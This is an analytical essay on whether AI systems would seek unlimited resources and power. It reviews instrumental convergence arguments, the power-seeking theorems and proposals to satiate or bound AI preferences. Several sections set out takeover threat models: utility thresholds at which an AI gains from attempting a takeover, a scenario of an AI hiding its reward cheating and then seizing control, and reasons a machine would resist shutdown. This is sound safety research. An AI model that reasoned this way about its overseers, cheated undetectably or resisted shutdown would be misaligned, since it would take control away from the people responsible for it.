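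The history only partly supports such a discovery. Yudkowsky did not get the prediction from the Extropian ideal, since in 1998 he thought a superintelligence would discard arbitrary goals and might not need atoms. Bradbury, who had proposed dismantling whole solar systems, argued that more matter would soon be of little use. So people on the list could hold the ideal without the prediction. But Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky read and influenced one another for years, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

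The assumption's origin can also matter by influencing which questions people study. In 2003 Bostrom listed technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop, including self-copying space probes, mind uploading, the reanimation of frozen bodies and fully realistic virtual reality. An Extropian of 1993 would have recognised nearly all of them. Bostrom also wrote that machines superhuman in only one field were "worth exploring", but he set them aside to concentrate on a general superintelligence. He was entitled to choose his subject, but if most people who study a question make the same choice, they may learn a lot about one possible future without learning much about how likely it is.

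A group of economists or trade unionists might have started with hundreds of limited systems, sold by rival companies and regulated by governments. They would have asked who profits from such systems and who answers for their mistakes, and might never have considered the problem of a single machine with one permanent goal. Their starting point would have had its own bias, and they might have missed a real danger. A good way to correct either bias is to have more kinds of people work on the question. Rejecting the arguments of the early writers on AI risk because of who they were would not help.

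Those arguments no longer depend on the ideal. Yudkowsky's case, which the economist Bryan Caplan responded to on Econlib (2016), was a series of theses about goals and means, none of which required a reader to want immortality or distant galaxies. Caplan did not need the history of the Extropians to disagree. He found the prospect Yudkowsky described no scarier than the unpleasant governments that already exist, and said a greater role for AIs made him "a little less worried", given how much human error and passion had figured in nuclear politics.

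## Why a machine's demand for resources might never end

Instrumental convergence, one of the theses that Caplan answered, holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival and resources. If the thesis is true, an AI might want the whole reachable universe as a means to a mundane goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential argument for the thesis, and Bostrom later extended it to goals that look modest.

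### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. When he presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot that plays chess, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

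The argument begins with consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning petrol without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expected an AI that can rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Almost every goal requires some space, time, matter and energy, and an agent with more of them can usually achieve more. Unless its goal concerns other people, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

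*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a chess-playing robot would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because it needs computing power to search for good moves and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would benefit from getting resources early, since it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Because most resources are in space, it would also want to explore space and reach each new region first.

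However, the robot's endless demand for resources comes from its goal. Omohundro gave it a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible, so no number of wins is enough. A robot whose only goal was to win tonight's game might steal some computing time this afternoon, but it would have little use for resources elsewhere in the solar system. The coffee drinker who stops at two cups shows that consistency doesn't make a goal unlimited. Omohundro showed how an unlimited goal leads to an unlimited demand for resources, but his argument gives no reason to think a limited goal would do the same, though it might still lead to theft or worse.

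### When even tiny gains are worth having

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) tried to explain why a machine's demand for resources might never end. He called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. That might seem likely because status, friends and mates are often what drive people to gather far more than they need to live.

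He argued first that the value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them. Today a ton of rock from another solar system would be useless to almost everyone. With mature technology, a superintelligence could turn the same rock into computers that let it think faster, backup copies of itself, or defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

Bostrom then argued that acquiring distant resources would become far easier. Once someone can build a spacecraft that copies itself, they can obtain a large part of the observable universe by building and launching a single successful one, so even a very small benefit would justify the effort. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build ever stronger defences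 around it. Suppose these defences would lower the chance of ever losing the planet by one in a billion. They would be worth building if the resources needed were worth less to the machine than a billionth of the planet's value, and a launch like the one Armstrong and Sandberg imagined, with 30-gram probes, might well need less than that.

Bostrom concluded from this that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would give a superintelligence a reason to acquire resources without limit. But he was writing about a singleton with mature technology, and he made exceptions for agents that have rivals or less advanced technology. With immature technology, expanding may use more resources than it yields. Rivals of similar power may already have taken everything within reach, or the agent may have strategic reasons to hold back that nobody yet understands well. Every AI system in use in 2026 falls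 under both exceptions, so the argument is about what some later system might do.

Even for a singleton, launching probes may carry risks beyond using up the resources needed to build them. Bostrom noted that a singleton unsure of its own stability might choose not to develop technologies that could threaten it. Self-copying probes could be one such technology, because they would spend millions of years beyond their maker's control. If their goals drifted as they copied themselves, some might come back as rivals. A machine that cared only about its home planet might then be safer if it never launched any. Bostrom's argument works only if the machine can copy its goals so reliably that this danger is smaller than the benefit of launching probes, which may be tiny.

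### Thirty-two paperclips

Even a goal that specifies an exact number could lead an AI to keep acquiring resources. In a footnote, Bostrom considered an AI that wants only "to make 32 paperclips". Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check again and again. Each check would help less than the one before, but if the AI had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and acquiring resources to do so. Bostrom specified that this holds only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the AI.

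A small calculation shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI, that it starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and that each check halves this chance. The first check is worth 0.005 to it, the second 0.0025, and so on. If the AI loses nothing by checking, it never has a reason to stop. If it loses a millionth of the value of success with each check, it stops after 13, because the fourteenth would gain it less than it loses.

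Unlike the original paperclip machine, this one has a limited goal, and it demands resources because it wants to be certain of achieving that goal. To prevent this, an engineer would have to make checking count against the AI's own objectives. The electricity bill would not limit the checking, because the AI doesn't care about it.

### A gamble on taking over

An AI that could be stopped also has to consider whether trying to seize resources is worth the risk. That depends on how soon extra resources stop mattering to the AI. A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully, and open-ended if more resources always satisfy it appreciably better.

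Suppose an AI can cooperate with people and receive 1 unit of resources for certain, or try to take over. A takeover succeeds with probability *p* and yields 1,000,000 units. If it fails, the AI gets nothing. With a utility function *u* for which *u*(0) = 0, trying to take over is the better choice when

*p* × *u*(1,000,000) > *u*(what cooperation yields)

| Utility of *x* units | What cooperation yields | Takeover pays if *p* is above about |
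|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 unit | 0.000001 |
| *x*/(*x* + 0.01) | 1 unit | 0.99 |
| *x*/(*x* + 0.01) | 0.001 units | 0.09 |
| *x*/(*x* + 0.01) + 0.001*x* | 1 unit | 0.001 |

For the AI in the first row, a million units are a million times as good as one, so it should try to take over even if it will almost certainly fail. The AI in the second row has a satiable preference, and its utility can never reach 1. A hundredth of a unit takes it halfway there, and a whole unit takes it 99 per cent of the way. Taking over could add only the last 1 per cent and would risk the rest, so this AI should cooperate unless it is about 99 per cent sure of winning.

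In the third row, people give the same AI only a thousandth of a unit. That leaves it with about 9 per cent of the utility it could have, so a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth trying for it. People could make the AI safe again by giving it a millionth of what it would gain by winning.

Diminishing returns alone don't make a preference satiable. If the AI's utility were the natural logarithm of 1 + 100*x*, each further unit would be worth less than the one before, but each doubling of an already large amount would add about the same utility. The threshold would be about 0.25 for a prize of a million units and 0.14 for a prize of a trillion, and would keep falling as the prize grew. With the satiable preference in the second row, a larger prize barely changes the threshold.

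Carl Shulman developed this kind of reasoning into a criticism in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, so it has less motive to start one. Its choice depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with winning or losing a conflict. Shulman suggested that if developers can't make AIs reliably safe, they could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy and by credibly committing to satisfy them.

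His proposal could work even if nobody gives an AI the right final goal. A machine that cares only about paperclips might still prefer a guaranteed small workshop to a dangerous war for the galaxy. But the proposal works only if some number of paperclips would satisfy the machine and it has a real chance of losing the war.

### One preference that never runs out

The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to relying on satiable preferences. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, published online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare two human desires. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone with enough air keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters. The desire to make the world better is different, because there is always more to do.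 Someone with both desires can always use more resources, however much oxygen they have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a great many preferences, and if even one is open-ended, the AI will want the rest of the universe for it.

In the example, when the AI has 1 unit, the added open-ended preference supplies about a thousandth of its utility, so someone who watched the AI handle small amounts might never notice it. With a million units, the same preference supplies 1,000 of the AI's 1,001 points of utility, so the threshold for a takeover falls from 99 per cent to a tenth of 1 per cent. Keeping the threshold near 50 per cent would require a weight of about a millionth on that preference instead of a thousandth. A larger prize would require a proportionally smaller weight, so almost any weight would be too large for an AI that might win a galaxy.

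Yudkowsky and Soares consider it likely that at least one of an AI's preferences will be open-ended, and one is enough, as with Hanson's civilisations. If an AI had 100 preferences and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 99.4 per cent. But one training process shapes all of an AI's preferences, so they are not separate in the way that civilisations on different stars are. If that process tended to limit every preference, having 100 might be little more dangerous than having one.

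In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gave a reason why an AI's demand for resources might never end. He thought a utility function that covers everything the AI knows about the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort. Since nobody deliberately chooses the preferences that come out of training, he expected at least some of them to lack these limits. This is plausible if training favours simple preferences, but the AI's training tasks matter too. Many of them end when the AI has fixed a program or answered a question, and a preference that is satisfied at that point might be just as simple as one without limits.

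Yudkowsky and Soares add that a satiable AI may find other uses for the universe. It may never be certain that it has achieved its goal, like the machine with 32 paperclips. Or it may want to protect something forever, and build defences against distant aliens that might arrive millions of years from now. An AI that only wanted one particular car to be red could use more energy to check the colour and stop anyone from repainting it. Like Bostrom's reasons, these apply only if the AI gives up little or nothing to get the extra resources.

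An AI with a limited demand for resources could also kill people before that demand was met. One that wanted the resources of only a few solar systems would still have to start on Earth, and might make it uninhabitable by mining it. It might also kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. The danger therefore depends on where the machine starts and whether it cares about anyone else, as well as on how much it wants.

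The size of the solar system offers little protection from such a machine. Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sun's light, the same share as $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that is no reason to expect him to send it to you. Similarly, an AI that builds collectors all around the sun would need some reason to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, even though it would lose only that tiny share of the light by doing so.

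The gap would take little from the AI, however, which also works in people's favour. An AI with so many preferences that one is probably open-ended might also be slightly fond of human beings, and that might be enough for it to accept the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that wanted to keep humanity around would probably be bad news. They may be right, because a preference about people could be as strange as any other, and people living as they wish might not satisfy it.

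### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith reviewed the book's argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. He accepted that AIs built with current methods may well have alien motives, but he questioned whether they would have many, since some of the scenarios that worry researchers involve an AI that wants only one thing, such as a high score in training. He also thought that an AI might not attempt a takeover even if one of its preferences made it attractive.

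Carlsmith divides an AI's decision whether to take over into four parts. Its ambition, or how much it wants the power it could gain, is weighed against its satisfaction with the best peaceful option, its aversion to failing, and its inhibitions about the act itself. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI is so dominant that taking over has effectively no downside, so any benefit is enough. He doesn't think people should assume this, especially about the AIs that come before superintelligence, which he hopes will do much of the work of making later ones safe.

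If a failed takeover left the AI in the last row of the table with −100 points of utility instead of zero, the threshold would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Adding an inhibition that subtracted 500 points for any takeover attempt, successful or not, would raise it to about 55 per cent. The AI would then cooperate in most situations, even though its open-ended preference would be as strong as before.

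The more certain an AI is of success, the less fear of failure restrains it, until only its inhibition against taking power remains. Carlsmith admits that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. His reply is therefore weaker for an AI that could win easily and in many different ways, because it then depends entirely on inhibitions that developers would have to train into the AI and could not safely test.

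Carlsmith is more worried that developers will make AIs ambitious on purpose. Customers will want systems that pursue results over months or years, which gives those systems some reason to gain power along the way. Yudkowsky makes the point more harshly, arguing that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. But Carlsmith notes that a business seeking results in a few years has no obvious commercial reason to build an AI that cares about every galaxy for the rest of time. He also thinks an AI could pursue a long-term result because someone told it to, without caring about the result for its own sake, much as an honest accountant can work hard to save a client money and still refuse to commit fraud.

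### Keeping an AI satisfied

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns Shulman's suggestion into a procedure. Training often gives AIs preferences that nobody intended, and some of these would be easy to satisfy. An AI might want a high score for its work, for example, and developers could simply give it one. If they refuse, they create an unnecessary conflict. Redwood compares such preferences to hunger, which has little to do with being a good person but can make almost anyone steal if they have no honest way to eat.

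The post applies this to a scenario by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an imaginary AI called Alex wants reward and sometimes cheats to get it. Its developers catch and punish some of the cheating, which teaches Alex to cheat in ways they can't detect. After many rounds of this, Alex seizes control so that nobody can withhold its reward again. Redwood suggests that the developers could instead have asked Alex what it wanted and given it nearly full reward for every task unless they caught it trying to undermine them. Alex would then have had much less reason to revolt.

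To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, adjusting the payment until the AI was indifferent. An AI whose preferences are all cheap to satisfy should then cooperate unless it thinks its chance of taking over is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it is 80 per cent confident, the threshold is about 79 per cent. Trust is therefore as important as generosity, and Redwood wants developers to keep their promises to pay even during experiments.

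The procedure can't reveal every danger, because it offers only small prizes. If the largest prize were ten units, the AI in the last row of the table would accept fewer than three units in place of the gamble, although it would risk almost everything for a million. Redwood acknowledges that the method gives no protection against ambitions the AI keeps to itself. It could even make them worse. If easily satisfied preferences account for 90 per cent of an AI's motivation and a hidden wish for power for the other 10 per cent, satisfying those preferences leaves the wish for power as its main motivation, restrained mainly by the AI's fear of losing what it has.

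An AI may also have preferences that take little to satisfy but hide them or not know about them. When the post's author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and offered to donate to charity on its behalf, the model generally denied having such preferences. The author was unsure how much to believe these denials, because the model seemed to regard having them as shameful. A satisfied AI might also work less hard, although Redwood thinks a little further training could probably fix that.

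Developers could also try to create a satiable AI instead of hoping that training happens to produce one. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. They suggest aiming for a utility function such as

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Like the satiable function in the table, it can never exceed 1. Suppose that such an AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 per cent chance that people will honour an offer of payment. An offer worth about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, and if the AI discounts later payments by 10 per cent a year, people could pay this as a wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want more than half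 the universe.

The AI doesn't have to be nearly this risk-averse. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for superintelligent labour. Too much risk aversion could also cause problems, since an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

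Thornley and MacAskill think an AI with no interest in resources would plausibly be even better, but they doubt that developers could easily train one. Resources help with almost any goal, and many training tasks will require AIs to acquire them. So they accept instrumental convergence and propose changing how strongly the AI values each additional dollar.

This attitude is hard to train. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that future AIs might recognise fake gambles, so developers may have to train them on choices with real money. That limits training to small sums, whereas a takeover would put everything at stake. The difference matters because the open-ended preference in the table hardly affects choices about a few units but dominates choices about a million. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the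 proposal's authors was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were better for earlier systems.

No payment would be enough for a machine that was nearly certain to win, because it could be more confident of victory than of being paid. Redwood and Forethought accept this, but they hope that earlier AIs, if satisfied, will help people align the more powerful ones that follow.

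### Short horizons and discounted futures

Developers could also limit how far into the future an AI's preferences reach. Power usually takes time to gain and use, so an AI that cares only about the next hour has little reason to begin a long campaign for it. Carlsmith thinks AIs with short horizons could be useful for many jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour. An AI with a ten-year horizon would have no use for distant stars, but it might still want every data centre on Earth. Redwood also warns that short-term preferences could be unstable and turn into longer-term ones while an AI is in use.

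Discounting never reduces the value of later benefits to zero, but at 10 per cent a year, a unit of resources that arrives in 100 years is worth less than one ten-thousandth of a unit today. An AI that discounted at this rate would have little reason to risk a war now for the sake of other solar systems, because resources gained so far in the future would be worth much less to it.

Bostrom pointed out, however, that discounting need not end expansion. An AI that plans to launch a probe 100 million years from now discounts both the probe's cost and its return, so if the launch would be worthwhile at that time, it is worthwhile in the plan. The delay between the cost and the return does matter. If the return takes 100 years to arrive, an AI with an annual discount rate of 5 per cent will launch the probe only if the return is at least 130 times the cost. This rules out slow, expensive projects,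 but a probe that costs almost nothing and yields a whole solar system's resources could easily meet that threshold.

### An AI that settles for good enough

An agent that satisfices accepts any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Satisficing differs from having a satiable preference. The AI with 32 paperclips had a satiable preference but still tried to make its chance of success as high as possible, so it kept checking. An AI that satisficed could decide that a 99 per cent chance was enough and stop checking.

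Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of a lazy AI in *Can we just make it lazy?*, another of the online supplements to their book. They imagine a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. An AI that satisfices, or settles for a good enough result, could still build a machine that does its utmost, because that is one way to get such a result. A lazy AI could also rewrite itself to be less lazy if that was the easiest way to finish the job.

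A satisficing AI may therefore create a more ambitious one, but it won't necessarily do so. If it takes the first adequate plan it finds, it may do the work itself in some ordinary way. But it has no reason to avoid the dangerous plan, and it may choose many times. If one adequate plan in a million involved building an unlimited successor and the AI picked adequate plans at random, the chance of it picking a dangerous plan at least once in a million choices would be about 63 per cent. Satisficing is therefore not enough, and developers would also need to give the AI a preference against creating such successors.

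### Putting a price on side effects

If an agent keeps acquiring resources forever only when doing so has no downside for it, developers might try training an AI to count each unit of resources it takes, or each change it makes to the world beyond its task, as a small loss.

In the worked example, suppose the AI with the satiable preference loses 0.0001 points for every unit it holds. It would want only about ten units, because it would lose more points than it gained from any further unit. The AI that also has the small open-ended preference, worth 0.001 points per unit, would stop at about ten units if the penalty were 0.0011 points per unit, but would still want everything if the penalty were 0.0009. Developers would therefore have to know how strong the AI's open-ended preferences were, or set the penalty so high that the AI might refuse to do useful work.

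They would also have to define what the charge covered. Carlsmith describes the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, in which an AI that can't use a forbidden method finds a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. If the charge applied only to resources that the AI owned, the AI could persuade a company to own them and use them on its behalf. An AI with an absolute rule may focus excessively on avoiding the slightest chance of breaking it, and may have no acceptable option when two such rules conflict. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite constraints, which a large enough gain could in principle outweigh.

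Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such training would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a large international effort to penalise an AI whenever it does more than a problem requires. They predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail as the AI grew more capable and changed itself. They argue that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler plan than pushing it by just the right small amount without building anything else that pushes harder. Carlsmith raises the same danger on a smaller scale. An AI that strongly dislikes lying might still build a second AI that lies for it, so developers would also have to make the first one care about what its successors do.

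## What theorems about power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words, and sceptics answered that they had simply imagined machines with human ambitions. Several researchers have since tried to settle the question with mathematics. They describe an agent and its surroundings precisely, leave the agent's goal open, and try to prove that most goals would lead it to seek power. The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

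### Power in a decision process

The proof uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number each time it is in the state. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a delayed reward counts. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

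Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, they measure it as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting there could collect, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

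Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave, and the other to a landing from which it can enter any of four rooms and stay there. The reward for each of these five end states is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot's power in the shutdown state is 1/2, the average reward. Its power on the landing is 4/5, the average of the best of four rewards. If the robot cares only about where it ends up, shutdown is its best choice one time in five, because each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

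The theorem does not require random rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 5 to the robot and the rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. This robot wants to shut down. But the same five numbers can be distributed in 120 ways, and only 24 of them put the 5 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues count how many of these rearrangements favour each option. They proved that if the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first door as the second, whatever the starting numbers. Usually the first door also offers something extra that could be best for some goal, and then strictly more rearrangements favour it for at least some sets of numbers.

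Another result covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. They tend not to end up in any particular state they can't leave, so they tend to avoid shutdown when they could end up elsewhere. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts at first, because "game over" is a single state and a living player can reach thousands of others.

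However, the move that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time because it is a detour for most goals. They also noted that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

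Later theorems relax some of these conditions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a wider class of decision-makers whose goals someone could replace, and Krakovna and Kramar extended it in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training. But Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which makes the original theorem harder to apply to real systems.

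### Twenty rooms behind the shutdown door

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on modeling shutdown as a single state. He replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep.

Suppose the example has twenty such states behind the shutdown door. There are now 24 end states, so entering that door is best 83 per cent of the time. The robot's power behind it is 20/21, or about 0.95, compared with 0.8 on the landing. The theorem now implies that, under most goals, the robot does best by taking the door that people want it to take.

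If this worked on a real machine, engineers could remove the danger by building it a Dreamland. More likely, an intelligent robot would regard twenty ways of counting sheep as much the same and give them all the same reward. That would leave only five different end states again, and the door would be best one time in five. But this answer depends on a claim about what the robot cares about, as well as on counting states.

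The four-room example has the same problem. If the robot saw no difference between three of the rooms, shutdown would be best one time in three. If each room contained a chair that could stand in 1,000 places, and each position counted as a separate state with its own reward, shutdown would be best one time in 4,001, even though the building would be the same. Counting states therefore helps to predict behaviour only if each state is about equally likely to matter to the agent, and the theorem cannot establish that.

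Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good rewards, though they thought it might be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how training works, which their model doesn't include.

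### A universe made of bits

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents who care enough about the future would accumulate resources at others' expense. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly, in a universe of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and the share it gives a region determines what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible final states equally.

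Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region and can take resources from it while recovering whatever it spends to do so, at least one of its optimal strategies takes them. If the resources would also let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some. Even if the agent cares slightly about the region, it will still interfere when the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. For example, it will interfere if the resources would raise the value of the other regions from 100 to 103 and the region's best and worst states differ by only 2.

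They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or burned out. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. Suppose an agent wants 1s in its own region, which starts with twenty 0s. People live in another region of twenty bits, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Using only its own region, the agent can burn ten bits to turn the other ten into 1s. If it instead burns all twenty bits in the people's region, it can turn all twenty of its own into 1s.

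| What the agent wants in its own region | People's bits it must burn |
|---|---|
| As many 1s as possible | 20 |
| Fifteen 1s, with no value in more | 10 |
| Ten 1s, with no value in more | 0 |

All three agents fit the model. The last one has no reason either to burn the people's bits or to spare them, so it is safe only by luck. The theorems establish that an agent takes resources when they help it achieve its goal, but how much it takes depends on that goal, which the modeller chooses. As with Bostrom's argument, a satiable preference can greatly reduce the amount.

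The model also assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, that it always finds the best strategy, and that it can predict how anyone else in the universe will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could do this, but they expect a powerful enough system to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how.

They used the model to answer Frank Tipler, the physicist who proposed the Omega Point, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. They replied that such a machine would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. That seems unlikely, since a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. They also argued, against people who expect machines to trade with humans, that an agent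 will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. Both answers hold if the agent hardly cares about people and can take what it wants without serious risk, but the model assumes these conditions, so it can't be used to show that a real AI would meet them.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

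1. Power would make many different goals easier to achieve.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

He thinks that the usual argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI, which he takes from Carlsmith, needs the third claim.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim does not follow from the second, because the second does not specify how much power an agent wants. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a small way of pursuing power.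 Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people would not want to even if they were sure to succeed.

Misalignment could make the third claim true, but only if it were severe. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but probably harmless. Thorstad describes two more dangerous kinds of misalignment. An AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might have another goal that it could advance far enough to outweigh the harm. An AI with an open-ended preference could easily be misaligned in the second way. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such systems, partly because language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, since a model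 can give the right answer in conversation and still do something else when it acts.

The third claim is also stronger than it needs to be to justify worry. It is about a wide range of agents, but a single very powerful one might be enough.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what would follow if a superintelligence called Sia had random desires. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

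Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, then for any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Suppose Sia has 100 complete plans, each equally likely to be her favourite, and 99 of them begin with improving her technology. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that her favourite begins with improving her technology. In an online discussion of this kind of objection, Gallow said he was not at all confident about what random desires would lead to in such a case, and defended only the comparison between pairs.

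In a similar example from Gallow's paper, Sia can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are five prizes and her desires are random, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she waits the other four times. Gallow finds that random desires create a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires. The last is the most disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

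Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe, since a bias can make an outcome more likely and still leave it unlikely. For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

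The bias towards more choices can also lead Sia to risk her survival. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that if she survives she faces the same decision again. Gallow shows that, other things being equal, she may well prefer roulette, since it leads to more possible choices. The same bias could favour an attempted takeover, which might destroy the AI but would give it far more choices if it succeeded.

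### Power without counting states

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea that Thorstad and Gallow criticise. He compares positions by the lotteries an agent could bring about from them, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the other, whatever its goals, then practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. He also considers two looser definitions of power that, like Turner's, allow relabelling. They apply to more choices but support weaker predictions.

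A machine that is on can usually do nothing, in which case events should go much as they would if it were off. Staying on therefore keeps those prospects available and adds others, however finely we divide up the states. This is a better reason to expect machines to resist shutdown than counting the states each choice can lead to. Tarsney admits that the argument is an idealisation, which could fail if people who wanted the machine off reacted badly when it stayed on.

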